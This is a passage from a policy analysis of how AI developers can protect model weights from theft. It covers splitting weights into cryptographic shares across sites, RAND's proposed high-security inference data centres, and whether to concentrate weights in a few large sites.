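A developer that uses only one supplier also has less power to bargain over prices, and could be left without enough computing capacity if the supplier reclaimed its machines. Keeping weights at a second supplier does little to solve either problem, because sending a 4-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than an hour, while finding enough free chips and adapting the software to them can take much longer. The developer could keep most of its bargaining power by reserving capacity at the second supplier and testing its software there with a small, harmless model, then sending the real weights only if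 it decided to move. But if it left a partner such as Amazon or Google, it could also lose the customers who buy the model through that partner's cloud.

A developer bears most of these costs itself, but Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a security breach could cause. A company that spends heavily on security can also fall behind rivals that do not. Developers therefore have a reason to keep more copies, and in less secure places, than would be best for everyone else. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and should be required to.

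### Splitting the weights between sites

Instead of closing sites, a developer could arrange its weights so that no site has a full set. This is fairly cheap for an archive. In the simplest method, the developer generates a random file, R, the same size as the weights file, W, and computes a third file:

S = W ⊕ R

The developer generates a random file R the same size as the weights file W, then creates a file S in which, as in the erasure-coding example, each bit is 1 where the bits of W and R differ. The developer stores R at one site and S at another, then deletes W. Comparing R and S in the same way recovers W. Either file alone looks like random noise, whereas one piece of a simple erasure-coded file can contain half the weights. The two files take up 8 terabytes for a 4-terabyte model. The developer can save space by encrypting the weights and splitting only the key this way.

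More elaborate methods produce three shares, any two of which are enough to recover the weights. Suppose the three sites have yearly risks of 1, 2 and 5 per cent:

| What each site stores | Chance that thieves get the weights in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy | 7.8% | 33% |
| One share, never changed | 0.17% | 3.5% |
| One share, replaced every year | 0.17% | 0.8% |

The developer can also lose any one site without losing the model. Finished weights never change, so unless the developer replaces the shares, one stolen in 2027 would still work with one stolen in 2030, and the risk grows quickly. If the developer makes new random shares every year and deletes the old ones, a thief has to rob two sites in the same year. All these figures depend on the sites being independent, and the protection mostly disappears if one administrator can log in to two of them.

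Splitting an archive does not protect the model while it is running, because the machine that recovers the weights then holds a full copy. To avoid this, the developer could run half of the model's layers at one site and the other half at another. Each token would have to pass through both halves before the model could start the next one. If the sites were 1,000 kilometres apart, the round trip through fibre would add about 10 milliseconds per token. At 20 tokens per second, a 500-token answer normally takes 25 seconds, and this delay would increase that to about 30. With the sites 10,000 kilometres apart, the answer would take about 75 seconds.

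Serving half a model from each of two separately run sites would add a tolerable delay if the sites were in neighbouring cities, but the service would stop whenever either site failed. If each site worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the service would be down for about 17 hours a year. Half a model might also be worth stealing, if RAND is right to assume that a tenth could be enough. No frontier developer is publicly known to split a model this way.

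### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites that would run finished models at SL5. Their computer systems would consist of strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Prompts could enter through one diode and answers leave through another, so an intruder would never have an ordinary two-way connection to the machines with the weights. But a diode does not check what passes through it, so other parts of the system would have to stop weights from leaving disguised as answers.

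RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible, which leaves fewer places for flaws. For the most critical parts it recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to check that a design meets its specification. A proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but only if the specification covers everything that matters.

According to RAND, developers could build these sites today with proven technologies. RAND was less optimistic in 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach, but the new proposal covers only running a finished model, which needs far less outside data and far fewer software changes than developing one. The sites themselves are not ready, and RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

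RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the sites less suitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be especially awkward for a public service, because engineers regularly improve how the model runs, and each change could require another round of checks.

A secure inference site also does not protect copies kept elsewhere. If the developer in the earlier example replaced its 5 per cent partner with a site at 0.1 per cent, its total risk would fall from 9.7 to 5 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from the other four domains. The training cluster is a particular problem because it holds a full set of weights before the secure site receives any.

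Nevo had proposed something similar in 2025, with the US government funding small pilot sites for inference. The sites would also serve as "emergency" homes for models that turned out after training to be critical to secure. Moving a model there would protect it only if the developer could then find and delete all other copies and nobody had already stolen one. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars.

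### Is it better to concentrate weights in a few large sites?

Many of the measures that protect weights have to be repeated at every site. A site that needs two cleared people on duty at all hours has to employ at least nine (2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), before allowing for holidays. Five sites would need 45 people and 20 would need 180, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of them. Every site also needs its own device to limit outgoing data and somebody to check that it works.

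This supports the view that a developer has to consolidate its weights before it can use the strongest protections. Guards, shielded rooms and isolated networks are expensive, and few developers could afford them at dozens of locations. Some protections do not require consolidation, since a registry or a key server can cover many sites.

The main objection is that one large site becomes a single target. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres are likely to be tempting targets for China and Russia and are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. Keeping the weights at one site makes sabotage easier, because an attacker who disables that site stops the whole service.

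The objection is weaker for theft, because a copy of a model is worth the same to a thief whether it is the only one or one of five. In the earlier example, the risk at the single site would have to rise from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent before closing the other four made theft more likely. The exception is a site that holds all of the developer's models, because thieves who broke in could take them all at once. The developer might therefore want to keep its most dangerous models in a separate domain at that site.

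Commercial pressure is a stronger reason to doubt that developers will keep only a few copies. Anthropic sells Claude through several clouds and keeps renting more capacity, and chips are so scarce that it cannot use only the most secure supplier. For a popular public model, a realistic aim is to drop the least secure domains or improve their security.

Developers can give up other copies with much less disruption. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to move them back into data centres. Removing those copies, or old checkpoints that nobody plans to use, would inconvenience some researchers but not affect customers.

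A developer could also keep its strongest models in a few well-protected domains and send only older ones to the rest. OpenAI promises local processing in the Emirates only for GPT-5.2, and Amazon guaranteed local processing for Claude Fable 5.1 in just one region. Neither company has given security as the reason, but these limits let them sell to customers in many countries without promising to keep their newest models in all of them.
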